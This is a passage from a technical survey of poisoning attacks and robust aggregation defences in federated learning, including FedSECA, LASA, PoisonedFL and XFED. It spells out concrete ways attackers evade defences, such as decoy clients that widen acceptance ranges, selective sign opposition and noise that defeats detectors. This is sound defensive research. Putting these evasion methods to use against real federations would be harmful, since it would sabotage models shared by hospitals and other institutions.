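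A second theorem bounds how far the poisoned model can drift from a model trained only by honest clients. The bound contains a factor of at least 2 to the power of the sum of the squared server learning rates. If the rate stayed at 1 for 150 rounds, this factor would be at least 2^150, so the bound is useful only if the learning rate falls quickly.

### Attackers who know AlignIns

Xu, Zhang and Hu tested two attacks designed to evade AlignIns. In one, each malicious client gives its update the signs of a randomly chosen honest update. In the other, it uses the principal signs. The backdoor worked 2.3% and 1.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, and less than 0.5% on CIFAR-100.

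The attack with the principal signs makes the malicious clients' updates match those signs perfectly, which step 4 is designed to reject. Both attacks also overwrite every sign in the update, which may destroy most of the backdoor before the server examines it. A better-informed attacker would aim for the median and change only as many large entries as needed to reach a typical share of matching signs and a typical cosine.

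Attackers could also widen the range that the server accepts, because a single extreme client raises the standard deviation σ while hardly moving the median. Suppose one malicious client among 20 sends an update in exactly the same direction as the model's parameters, giving a cosine of 1, while all other cosines are close to zero. The server rejects this client, but σ rises to about 0.22, and every other client with a cosine within 0.22 of the median passes. A second decoy could widen the range for the other measure by sending an update with no matching signs among its largest entries. If honest clients matched on about 60% of entries, σ for that measure would be at least 0.13, roughly twice as large as in the earlier example with two attackers. The other two of the four malicious clients would then have to plant the backdoor without the decoys' help, but with little risk of rejection.

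## FedSECA: electing a sign for each parameter before averaging

AlignIns rejects whole clients, so a hospital with unusual patients can lose all its influence in a round. In *FedSECA*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that keeps every client and filters its update entry by entry. The server first elects a sign for each parameter by a weighted vote, then averages only the entries that have the elected sign. The researchers designed FedSECA for small groups of institutions, where a competitor might sabotage the shared model or an outsider might intercept and alter updates. They assume that attackers may know the rule and every honest update, but that a majority of clients are honest.

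### An idea from model merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, developed sign election for a different purpose, which was to combine several copies of one model, each trained further on a different task, into a single model that can do all the tasks. If training raises a parameter by 0.4 in one copy and lowers it by 0.4 in another, averaging returns the parameter to its original value, which suits neither task. Such conflicts occur even between two copies and become more common as the number of copies grows.

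TIES-Merging keeps only the largest 20% of each copy's changes because Yadav and colleagues found that a copy performs its task about as well without the rest. For each parameter, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages the changes that have this sign.

In federated learning, voting by magnitude could let one attacker outvote several honest clients. If four honest clients each send 0.1 and an attacker sends −0.5, the elected sign is negative. FedSECA therefore counts signs without magnitudes, as signSGD does, but gives clients different voting weights.

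### Weighting the votes and limiting the entries

Let u_kj be client k's entry for parameter j, n the number of clients and d the number of parameters. The server compares the signs of every pair of clients:

ω(k, l) = (1/d) · Σ_j sign(u_kj) · sign(u_lj)

This is 1 if all signs match, 0 if half of them match and −1 if none do. Client k's voting weight, which Benjamin and colleagues call its concordance ratio, is

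ρ_k = max(0, (1/n) · Σ_l sign(ω(k, l)))

The sum includes the client itself. A client gains 1/n for each client whose signs match its own on more than half of the parameters, and loses 1/n for each client whose signs match on fewer than half. The elected sign is

s_j = sign(Σ_k ρ_k · sign(u_kj))

The researchers chose signs over cosine similarity because an attacker could align a few large entries with honest ones and corrupt the rest.

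An attacker who sends the elected sign can still do harm with entries that are too large. The server therefore changes the updates in three steps before it averages them:

1. Clipping to the round's median norm counters attackers who scale up a whole update.
2. Capping reduces each entry's magnitude to at most the median magnitude that clients sent for that parameter. An attacker could otherwise keep a normal norm but concentrate it on parameters where honest entries are small.
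3. Sparsification sets the smallest 90% of each client's entries to zero, judged by their original sizes. Small entries are mostly noise, and Little Is Enough hides its shifts among them.

For each parameter, the server averages the remaining entries that have the elected sign. The denominator excludes zeros and entries with the other sign, so a parameter can take a full-sized step even if only one client's entry remains. The vote uses the original updates.

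The server can also average the result with the previous round's. This momentum keeps the model updating when the clients disagree so much that no client has a vote.

### Two examples with five clients

Suppose clients A, B and C are honest and match one another on more than half of the signs. D and E are attackers who match each other but differ from the honest clients on most signs. Each honest client mostly agrees with three clients, including itself, and mostly disagrees with two, so its weight is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Each attacker mostly agrees with two and disagrees with three, which gives (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2, and the formula raises this to 0.

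For one parameter, the honest clients send 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, and both attackers send −0.5. The minus sign would win three to two if all votes counted equally, but with FedSECA's weights the plus sign wins 0.4 to 0.2. If all updates have the same norm and these entries survive sparsification, the median magnitude is 0.4 and the server averages 0.4 and 0.3 to get 0.35. Plain averaging of all five values would give −0.08.

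The honest clients have no margin for disagreement here. If A and C disagreed on balance, both would lose their votes, and B alone would choose every sign. If all three disagreed with one another, no client would have a vote.

In another federation, all five clients are honest, but E has unusual data and disagrees on balance with each of the others. A to D now have voting weights of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and E has none. Suppose A to D send 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for some parameter, and E sends 0.3. The plus sign wins. The server caps magnitudes at the median, 0.2, and averages the four positive entries, which are now 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and E's 0.2, to get 0.175. E's entry counts as much as anyone else's because it has the elected sign. Where E's sign differs from the elected one, the server ignores its entry, however large it is, so the model learns from E only where E agrees with the others' vote.

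### Why 51% agreement is enough

The weight depends only on the sign of ω. A client whose signs match another's on 51% of the parameters (ω = 0.02) gets the same 1/n added to its weight as one whose signs match on 99% (ω = 0.98).

This helps honest clients, since even slight agreement is meaningful in a large model. In the worked example for Little Is Enough, two honest updates match on about 50.3% of signs. With a million parameters, that is about six standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance, and FedSECA counts it as much as stronger agreement.

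However, an attacker can keep a full vote while opposing the other clients on up to 49% of the parameters. All parameters count equally towards ω, so the attacker can agree with the other clients on parameters with small gradients and oppose them on the parameters that matter most.

Suppose three honest clients each have an independent 72% chance of sending the right sign for a parameter. Any two of them match on 60% of the parameters, and all three match on 40%. Two attackers who know the right signs copy the honest clients where they are unanimous and send the wrong sign everywhere else. The attackers then match each honest client on about 65% of the parameters, more than the honest clients match one another. All five clients have a weight of 1, so wherever the honest clients split, the attackers' two votes and at least one wrong honest vote form a majority for the wrong sign. The vote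 is right on only 37% of the parameters, compared with 81% if the three honest clients voted alone.

That is as much damage as the same attackers could do to an unweighted vote. Accuracy loss may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because clients are more likely to split on parameters with small gradients. But the example shows that the weights, which stop attackers who oppose honest clients on almost every parameter, don't stop attackers who choose which parameters to oppose them on.

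Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the Little Is Enough attack evades the concordance ratio in their experiments. This is unsurprising with only three honest clients, because each makes up a third of the mean the attackers start from. By a rough calculation for z = 1, the malicious vector would match each honest client on about 63% of signs even if the honest entries were pure noise.

### Results on three datasets

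The main experiments used three small federations, each with two malicious clients:

- CIFAR-10 split unevenly among five clients, with a model trained from scratch.
- EuroSAT, satellite images of ten kinds of land use, split among seven clients by region.
- FedISIC, images of skin lesions in eight classes, split among six clients by hospital and device.

The models for EuroSAT and FedISIC had already learned from ImageNet. Clients trained for one pass through their data per round.

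Benjamin and colleagues measured F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1, and averaged them over the last five rounds. A model that assigns every CIFAR-10 image to the same class scores 0.02. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for FedSECA and six of the ten defences it was compared with, with the plain average as the undefended baseline. "Uniform push" shifts every parameter by about 0.1 against the honest direction, and "scaling" sends ten times the honest mean. "Copying" is the mimic attack that also caused problems for FLAegis.

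| Aggregation rule | No attack | Little Is Enough | Reversed mean | Uniform push | Wrong labels | Copying | Scaling | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Krum | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Centred clipping | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
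| Huber loss | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| FLDetector | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| TIES-Merging, equal votes | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| FedSECA | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

FedSECA had the highest score against three of the seven attacks and was the only rule that no attack defeated. Huber loss, which gives distant updates less weight, and the version of TIES-Merging with one vote per client each failed against three attacks.

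On the other datasets, the lowest score under any attack shows the same difference:

| Aggregation rule | EuroSAT, no attack | EuroSAT, lowest | FedISIC, no attack | FedISIC, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Huber loss | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| FLDetector | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| TIES-Merging, equal votes | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| FedSECA | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

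Without an attack, FedSECA scores only 0.01 lower than plain averaging on EuroSAT. On FedISIC, it scores 0.51 compared with 0.77, a loss that is hard to justify for hospitals that trust one another. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that FedSECA removes small gradients that the model needs to tell similar lesions apart. But sparsification can explain little of the loss, because their version of TIES-Merging also drops 90% of entries and scores 0.75. The cause is more likely capping, clipping, momentum or the voting weights, which may suppress updates from hospitals with unusual patients.

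The comparison is also unfair to two older rules. The researchers set the trimmed mean to remove 20% of the values at each end. With five to seven clients, that removes only one value from each end, although there were two attackers. With five clients and two attackers, Krum compares each update with only its nearest neighbour. Two attackers who send almost the same vector are each other's nearest neighbours, so Krum will usually choose one of them. The comparison also leaves out SignGuard and FLTrust.

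The Min-Max attack in these tests adapted its strength to FedSECA, but it only varied how far to move in a fixed direction, so it could not have found the selective voting described above. The researchers also did not test backdoors or multi-round attacks such as PoisonedFL.

### What each step contributes

Benjamin and colleagues removed parts of FedSECA one at a time on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the mean over training without an attack and training under each of six attacks, which are all the attacks in the CIFAR-10 table except Min-Max.

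| Version | No attack | Little Is Enough | Reversed mean | Scaling | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Equal votes | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Whole updates weighted by ρ | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| No sparsification | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| No clipping | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| No capping | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
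| No clipping, capping or sparsification | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| No momentum | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The voting weights are essential against the reversed mean. With equal votes, two attackers can decide a parameter's sign if just one of the three honest clients votes with them, and the honest clients often disagree. The weights also help against wrong labels, where equal votes lower the score from 0.76 to 0.67, but they make little difference against the other attacks.

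Weighting whole updates by ρ, without checking the sign of each entry, scores only 0.23 under the Little Is Enough attack. This fits the finding that the attackers keep their votes. Benjamin and colleagues credit sparsification with filtering out the attackers, but every client keeps a tenth of its entries, including the attackers. More likely, the entries the attackers keep are mostly harmless. The attack subtracts a standard deviation from each mean, so its largest entries tend to be those where the honest mean was already negative, and these move the model in the right direction. An attacker who knew the rule could make the harmful entries large enough to be kept.

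Clipping alone does not stop scaled-up updates. With two attackers among five clients, the median magnitude can be as high as the largest honest one. Clipping alone scores only 0.17.

Without clipping, capping and sparsification, FedSECA scores 0.88 when nobody attacks, the same as plain averaging. Sign election therefore doesn't measurably lower the score in this test, and the loss comes from the other three steps. The researchers state that the full rule has the best average, but the version without momentum scores slightly higher. They keep momentum as an option for clients whose data differ so much that every vote could drop to zero.

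### More clients

With five to seven clients, one hospital changing its vote can change the elected sign, so results from three such federations may not carry over to others. Benjamin and colleagues also tested 64 clients with evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data. Training remained stable with 31 malicious clients (48%) and collapsed once attackers were a majority. Evenly distributed data is the easier case, because honest clients then tend to agree overall.

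Without an attack, FedSECA scored slightly lower than plain averaging with five clients (87.2 against 89.1 out of 100) but higher with 50 (69.7 against 67.4) and 200 (55.3 against 48.1). The researchers attribute the gain to removing noisy entries. It may also come from larger steps, since FedSECA divides by the number of matching entries instead of the number of clients. In the largest federation, each client had only 250 images, and larger steps would help a model that had not finished learning after 50 rounds.

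Comparing every pair of clients makes the rule slow. For a model with 11.2 million parameters, one aggregation on an ordinary processor took 5 seconds with four clients, nearly 8 minutes with 64 and over two hours with 256. Plain averaging with 256 clients took 12 seconds. The code was not optimised, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. For large federations, the researchers recommend selecting a smaller group of clients before aggregating.

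### LASA: filtering each layer by its share of positive signs

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) introduced LASA in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, at about the same time as FedSECA and before their work on AlignIns. LASA also removes small entries, but it judges each client's update layer by layer, so a client whose update is rejected in one layer can still contribute to the others.

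The server first sets the smallest 30% of each update's entries to zero. For each layer, it then computes the norm of every client's entries and their sign purity, the share of non-zero entries that are positive:

purity = ½ · (1 + Σ sign(u_j) / Σ |sign(u_j)|)

A layer with 60 positive, 30 negative and 10 zero entries has a purity of 0.67. The server scores both numbers as AlignIns does, by how many standard deviations each is from the median, and averages the updates from clients whose scores are within set limits. The limit for purity was one standard deviation in most tests.

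LASA's purity applies SignGuard's sign count to each layer separately. It measures how many signs are positive but not which ones, whereas FedSECA compares signs parameter by parameter. For example, the layers (+, +, −, −) and (−, −, +, +) both have a purity of 0.5, although they differ in every sign. Counting by layer can still help, because in a count over the whole model, an excess of positive signs in one layer can cancel an excess of negative signs in another.

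This may explain why LASA did better than SignGuard against flipped signs. With a quarter of the clients malicious and data distributed evenly, LASA reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SignGuard 80.0%. On CIFAR-100, they reached 62.9% and 47.6%. Under the Little Is Enough and Min-Max attacks, their CIFAR-10 accuracies were within about half a percentage point of each other. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data under the ByzMean attack, LASA reached 56.0% and SignGuard 51.9%.

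Sparsification matters much less in LASA than in FedSECA. In an ablation with three attacks on each of CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, average accuracy was 86.3% with sparsification and 86.2% without. Xu, Zhang and Hu justify the step mainly with a theorem that bounds the distance between LASA's result and the honest average. Suitable sparsification makes this bound smaller. However, as with the guarantee for AlignIns, limiting the length of updates can be enough to meet the bound without sparsification, so the bound is weak evidence about the filter.

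LASA compares each client's purity with the median, whichever sign is more common, and has a separate filter for norms. This makes two objections by Benjamin and colleagues unconvincing: that LASA assumes most gradients are positive, and that sparsification cannot stop scaled-up updates. They did not compare LASA with FedSECA experimentally. A more serious weakness is that an attacker can match the purity of honest layers by flipping the signs of entries just above the 30% cutoff, much as ScaleSign matches the sign counts that SignGuard checks.

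## PoisonedFL: one harmful direction kept up over many rounds

Most of the rules above judge each round separately. LASA, for example, compares a client's update only with other updates from the same round. Attackers can exploit this by doing a little harm in every round and letting it build up. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack based on this idea. (These researchers did not write *Fall of Empires*.) The computer-vision conference CVPR published the final version in June 2025.

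### Why a fixed direction adds up

Suppose attackers manage to move a parameter by one small step in every round. If they choose the direction at random each time, the steps partly cancel, and after 100 rounds the parameter is typically √100 = 10 steps from where it started. If they always push the same way, it is 100 steps away. For cases in between, let f be the probability that the direction changes from one round to the next. After T rounds, the typical distance is about

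√(T · (1 − f)/f) steps

For 100 rounds, this gives 30 steps if f is 10% and 14 steps if f is 35%.

Xie, Fang and Gong measured how often two earlier attacks changed direction on MNIST, with a server that used the trimmed mean. In MPAF, fake clients pull the model towards a randomly chosen model. In the Fang attack, malicious clients recalculate their updates each round to distort the aggregated result as much as possible. MPAF always changed more than 35% of its signs between rounds. The Fang attack changed about 10% between rounds during the first 1,000 rounds, when the model's error was high. In the last 1,500 or so rounds, it changed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

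This explanation does not fit every earlier attack. Little Is Enough shifts all parameters the same way in every round, yet it had little effect on most defended models in the same paper. On the Purchase shopping data with the coordinate-wise median, the model's total change over training had a length of 25 under Little Is Enough and 709 under PoisonedFL. One possible reason is that Little Is Enough adds its shift to the mean of the honest updates, so its updates also help training. A uniform shift may also be fairly harmless, because adding the same amount to every weight that feeds a network's last layer raises all class scores equally and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas a random pattern raises some scores and lowers others.

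### Fixed signs and flexible sizes

PoisonedFL's attackers run fake clients. They see the shared model but no honest updates, and they do not know the aggregation rule. Before the attack, they randomly pick a plus or minus sign for each parameter, and all their clients use this pattern in every round. A random pattern works because moving a trained network far enough in a random direction ruins it. On CIFAR-10, six different patterns gave error rates of 88 to 90% under norm clipping and FLTrust, and 81 to 87% under FLAME.

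Only the sizes of the entries change. The attackers imitate the relative sizes in the model's recent changes and choose the overall length in proportion to the last change. They also check whether the model has been moving along their pattern. If it has not, the server has probably rejected their updates, so they send shorter ones. This check is sensitive because, with a million parameters, agreement on 50.2% of the signs is already four standard deviations above chance.

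The fake clients' updates are not always of normal size. At first, each is eight times as long as the model's last change. Much of the random variation between clients cancels in the average, so that change can be much shorter than a single honest update. In the worked example for Little Is Enough, the average of 120 honest updates is about 0.13 times as long as a single one, so eight times that length is close to an ordinary update. But the fake updates can grow over the rounds. If a sixth of the clients are fake and the server uses plain averaging, they move the model by 8/6, or about 1.3 times, its previous change, which makes the next fake updates longer still.

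Norm clipping limits this growth but does not stop the attack. In one test on CIFAR-10, the fake clients sent extremely long updates and did about as much damage under clipping as with carefully chosen lengths, because the server shortened the updates to a normal length.

The clipping bound in these experiments was the average norm of honest clients' updates in each round. Honest clients tend to send larger updates when the model is bad, so the bound may have risen as the attack progressed and allowed the attackers to send larger updates too.

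### Eight defences against PoisonedFL

The main experiments used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. Xie, Fang and Gong call this 20% because they divide the number of fake clients by the number of honest ones, but it is 16.7% of all clients. The server drew a tenth of the clients each round, and training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The researchers tested plain averaging and eight defences on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Purchase.

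The paper compares PoisonedFL with seven earlier attacks, five of which had access to every honest update. The table gives test errors in percent. Random guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on Purchase.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, strongest earlier attack | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, strongest earlier attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
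|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 34.99 | 90.02 | 90.02 | 8.26 | 26.02 | 70.72 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.75 | 45.02 | 90.00 | 11.09 | 17.04 | 73.59 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.47 | 61.04 | 90.01 | 16.73 | 50.22 | 70.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.68 | 67.73 | 90.00 | 8.35 | 70.02 | 53.86 |
| FLTrust | 34.83 | 46.51 | 88.81 | 21.45 | 65.16 | 67.27 |
| FLAME | 37.52 | 43.26 | 80.12 | 12.25 | 22.46 | 28.09 |

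On MNIST, PoisonedFL raised the error under FLTrust from 3.4% to 88.7%, while no earlier attack raised it above 12.6%. The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 when all clients had similar data, a condition that weakens attacks such as Min-Max. When there were 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, PoisonedFL still defeated every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

FLTrust's failure is surprising because its aggregated update never points against the server's own update. But this guarantee applies to each round separately and still allows most directions. If an update's cosine similarity with the server's is 0.1, its perpendicular component is 99.5% as long as the update itself. That component may do little harm in one round, but it adds up over many rounds if the attacker keeps the signs fixed.

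On Purchase, a fake client received 0.8% of the total trust on average, and an honest client received 0.7%. The fake clients' share varied five times as much between rounds as the honest clients' share. A fixed random pattern probably has a small positive cosine with the server's update in some rounds and a negative cosine in others, when it earns no trust.

These cosines are larger when the attack imitates the sizes of honest entries. Suppose honest updates are concentrated in 10,000 of a million parameters. A random pattern spread evenly over all million typically has a cosine of about ±0.001 with such an update. If the pattern is concentrated in the same 10,000 parameters, the cosine is typically about ±0.01. In the experiments, PoisonedFL was indeed much less effective against FLTrust and Multi-Krum when all entries had the same size.

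FLAME resisted the attack best on Purchase. It accepted 44% of the fake updates on average, but the model's total change had a length of only 66, compared with 254 to 709 under the other rules in the table. This result is little evidence for or against comparing updates by angle, however, because FLAME compares clients' whole models. Two clients' models share most of their values, so the angle between the models depends mainly on the distance between the updates, not on the angle between the updates.

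### Rules that count signs

Xie, Fang and Gong did not test any rule that counts signs or votes on them against PoisonedFL. SignGuard's sign count alone would probably miss PoisonedFL's random pattern, as it misses other attacks that keep sign counts intact.

A majority vote limits the size of each step, but the fake clients cast the same votes every round. If they hold a sixth of all votes, on average they win the vote on a parameter unless more than 60% of honest clients send the opposite sign. Honest clients will do so once the parameter has moved far enough to give them a clear gradient. Where their gradient stays close to zero, the parameter keeps drifting.

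Requiring more agreement among clients only slows the attack. Suppose 24 of 144 clients are fake and the honest signs are random. With the invariant aggregator's threshold of 0.2, about a third of the parameters would pass in each round, nearly all in the attackers' direction. The robust learning rate could make things worse, because with a high threshold the server would reverse the step on most parameters and steadily push the model opposite to the attackers' pattern, which is also a random direction.

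AlignIns might do better because it compares updates with the model's current parameters, which contain the sum of all past steps. Once the attack has moved the model along the pattern, fake updates have a positive cosine with the model. If a sixth of the clients have the same positive value and the honest values stay close to zero, the fake clients score about 2.7, well above the limit of 1. But by then the attack has already done some damage.

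### A detector for clients that never change their signs

Xie, Fang and Gong also designed a detector for their attack. The server counts how many signs change between each client's consecutive updates over recent rounds, and divides the clients into two groups by this count. If the groups are clearly separate, it removes the one with fewer changes and retrains the model. PoisonedFL's clients never change a sign, so the detector catches them easily.

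In an adapted version of the attack, each fake client reverses the signs of a small random share of its entries in every round and makes those entries tiny. The detector still worked on CIFAR-10 when the share was small. Above about 8%, it detected no fake clients, and the model was no better than random guessing under the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping. The attackers lose only about 8% of their progress, because the remaining entries keep the same signs from round to round.

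This threshold is oddly low. If a client reverses a random 8% of its signs each time, two successive updates differ in about 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 15%, of their signs. In the worked example, two honest updates differ in almost half. The detector should fail at 15% only if honest clients also changed few signs in this experiment. This is possible because an entry that is zero in both rounds counts as unchanged, and because honest clients have to counteract the same pattern in every round, which makes their own signs more constant.

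A second detector looked for clients that send nearly identical updates. The attackers evaded it by adding random noise about 1.2 times as long as the update. The attack still worked, probably because the noise mostly cancels when the server combines the fake clients' updates, leaving their shared direction. The researchers instead argue that it worked because the signs stayed consistent, but noise this strong reverses at least a fifth of them. In another test, on the Purchase dataset, the server rescaled the model's total change to a preset length. This lowered the error but left it high, because the attackers had already determined the direction of the change.

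A defence that uses information from past rounds can fail if it treats consistency as a sign of honesty. FLDetector does this. According to the supplement to the published paper, it classified all of PoisonedFL's clients as honest because their updates were highly predictable.

A server could instead measure how consistently each client's updates point in one direction, since the attack depends on that consistency. It could add up each client's updates over many rounds and divide the length of the sum by the total of the individual lengths. In the worked example, 100 updates from one honest client give a ratio of 0.14 because the random parts mostly cancel. A fake client that reverses 8% of its signs would stay above 0.9 if its entry sizes changed little. It could lower the ratio by changing direction more often, but its harm would then accumulate more slowly.

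The researchers did not test such a measure, and it has drawbacks. An honest client with unusual data may also push the model in one direction throughout training. As with signSGD-FD, the server must recognise returning clients. If it samples a tenth of all clients each round, it needs about 1,000 rounds to collect 100 updates from each, and attackers could register new accounts in the meantime.

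### XFED: attackers who never communicate

PoisonedFL needs many fake clients. Xie, Fang and Gong propose running them as emulators on ordinary computers, but concede that the attack is harder to carry out in a group of verified banks or hospitals. *XFED* adds that fake clients may fail the server's checks. Its own attack assumes that malware has infected real devices, usually 20% of them. The infected devices don't communicate with one another and have no access to other clients' updates or information about the defence.

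Each infected device first trains normally. It then pushes the result in the opposite direction, by a distance it estimates from past changes in the shared model. In *XFED*'s notation, this result is the device's whole model, not its update, so the opposite direction leads towards zero for every parameter. If the experiments followed this definition, the devices would all push in nearly the same direction without coordinating, because they all received the same model. That direction would change little from round to round, so the harm would add up much as it does in PoisonedFL.

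*XFED* compares its stronger variant with PoisonedFL. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the last tenth of training:

| Aggregation rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Fashion-MNIST, XFED | Fashion-MNIST, PoisonedFL | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.21 | 8.28 | 18.29 | 20.70 | 26.12 | 38.16 |
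| Multi-Krum | 12.50 | 4.69 | 9.86 | 3.96 | 21.93 | 3.48 |
| ClippedClustering | 80.10 | 5.60 | 19.94 | 3.33 | 63.21 | 5.57 |
| SignGuard | 81.18 | 6.87 | 35.24 | 4.15 | 28.42 | 7.23 |
| FLAME | 79.24 | 3.56 | 67.54 | 4.06 | 67.53 | 8.85 |
| FLTrust | 7.35 | 7.20 | 1.84 | 2.67 | 8.77 | 6.07 |

A push towards zero could explain why XFED does so much damage to ClippedClustering and SignGuard. The push makes the malicious updates similar to one another, so they can form the core of ClippedClustering's larger group. If about half of a network's weights are positive, it also leaves the sign counts that SignGuard checks close to normal. AlignIns, which *XFED* does not test, should detect such updates because they point away from the current model.

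PoisonedFL did far less damage in *XFED*'s tests than in its original experiments. On Fashion-MNIST under FLTrust, it lowered accuracy by less than three points, whereas it had originally raised the error by 72 points. The original experiments ran for 6,000 rounds with 1,440 clients, while *XFED*'s Fashion-MNIST test ran for 250 rounds with 40. Because the attack relies on accumulation, the shorter training may explain much of the gap, though the models and the distribution of the data also differed. Even in the shorter tests, PoisonedFL lowered SignGuard's accuracy by about 40 points in two of the eight settings.

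*XFED* recommends FLTrust wherever the server can collect a small trusted dataset. PoisonedFL's original results are a reason for caution, though, and the dataset must also be representative. On Purchase, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the researchers raised the bias in the trusted data from 0.1 to 0.7.

### Attacks that use accepted updates and client histories

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary-adaptive attack. Every defence accepts some range of updates and either rejects those outside it or gradually reduces their weight. The attackers control fewer than half of the clients and estimate this range from the last change to the shared model. They start from updates that the server would probably accept and alter their angle and signs slightly. Each round does little harm, but the attackers choose similar directions every time,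 so the model drifts away from where honest training would take it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against plain averaging and 12 defences, including SignGuard, FLAME and the robust learning rate. They conclude that it seriously threatens federated learning despite such defences. But they define the success rate as 1 minus the model's accuracy, which exaggerates the effect, because a model that reaches 70% accuracy without any attack would already count as a 30% success.

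An attacker who knows that a defence keeps records can plan its updates so that those records look acceptable. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, assume that malicious clients first send their updates to a server the attacker controls. This orchestrator knows the aggregation rule and the defence, keeps its own history of the malicious clients' updates, and adjusts new updates until they would pass the defence. It cannot see honest clients' updates, so it estimates them from the updates its own clients computed before tampering.

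In tests, this attack defeated MUD-HoG, a defence that uses the history of each client's gradients to identify attackers. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 92.62% to 9.22%, slightly worse than random guessing. The gradient history did not help because the orchestrator had the same history for its own clients and could predict how the defence would classify them.

Shaaban and colleagues propose another history-based defence, in which the server estimates each client's true gradient from its past updates and looks for current updates that do not fit. The server then repairs the model from stored records, which restored accuracy to about 90% and took at least 20 times less computation than retraining. But a check for inconsistency could accept PoisonedFL's clients, as FLDetector did, and an orchestrator that can simulate MUD-HoG could simulate this defence too.

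## Honest clients with unusual data: what voting and filtering cost them

Rules that vote on signs or reject outlying updates can produce bad updates even when nobody attacks. Suppose three honest clients hold equal amounts of data, and their gradients for one parameter are 1, 1 and −3. The mean is −1/3, so plain averaging raises the parameter, which lowers the clients' average error. In a majority vote, two of the three signs are positive, so the server lowers the parameter instead. If it moves the parameter by 0.01, the error falls by about 0.01 for each of the first two clients and rises by about 0.03 for the third. The robust learning rate also lowers the parameter if its threshold is above 1, because it then reverses the step that plain averaging would take.

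Larger batches would not help, because 1, 1 and −3 are already the gradients over all of each client's data.

Suppose client k's error is ½(x − a_k)², where x is the parameter and a_k is the value that best fits the client's data. If three clients have values of −1, −1 and 3, their gradients at x = 0 are 1, 1 and −3. Training with averaging brings x to the mean of the three values, 1/3, while training with the vote brings it close to their median, −1. The first two clients' errors are then almost zero under the vote, instead of 0.89 each under averaging, but the third client's error is 8 instead of 3.56. The average error is 2.67 under the vote and 1.78 under averaging.

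### Random signs that carry magnitudes

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, repair the vote by making each client's sign random. The probability of a plus sign depends on the client's gradient entry g and on a bound B, which must be at least as large as any client's entry for that parameter:

P(client sends +1) = (B + g) / (2B)

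With B = 3, each of the first two clients sends a plus sign with probability 4/6 = 2/3, and the third always sends a minus sign. The vote is right if at least one of the first two sends a minus sign, which has probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. That is slightly better than a coin toss, and better than the ordinary vote, which is always wrong here.

The method works because the expected value of a client's message is g/B. The expected sum of the votes is therefore the sum of the gradients divided by B, which has the same sign as the sum of the gradients. Each message still takes one bit.

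Jin and colleagues prove that more clients make the result more reliable. Let p be the probability of a wrong sign, averaged over all M clients. If p is below 1/2,

P(vote goes wrong) ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(M/2)

The condition concerns only the average, so some clients may send the wrong sign most of the time. In the example, p is 2/3 for ordinary signs and 4/9 for random ones. With 99 clients in the same proportions, the ordinary vote would still be wrong every time, while the vote with random signs would fail about 7% of the time by direct calculation, well below the bound of 54%.

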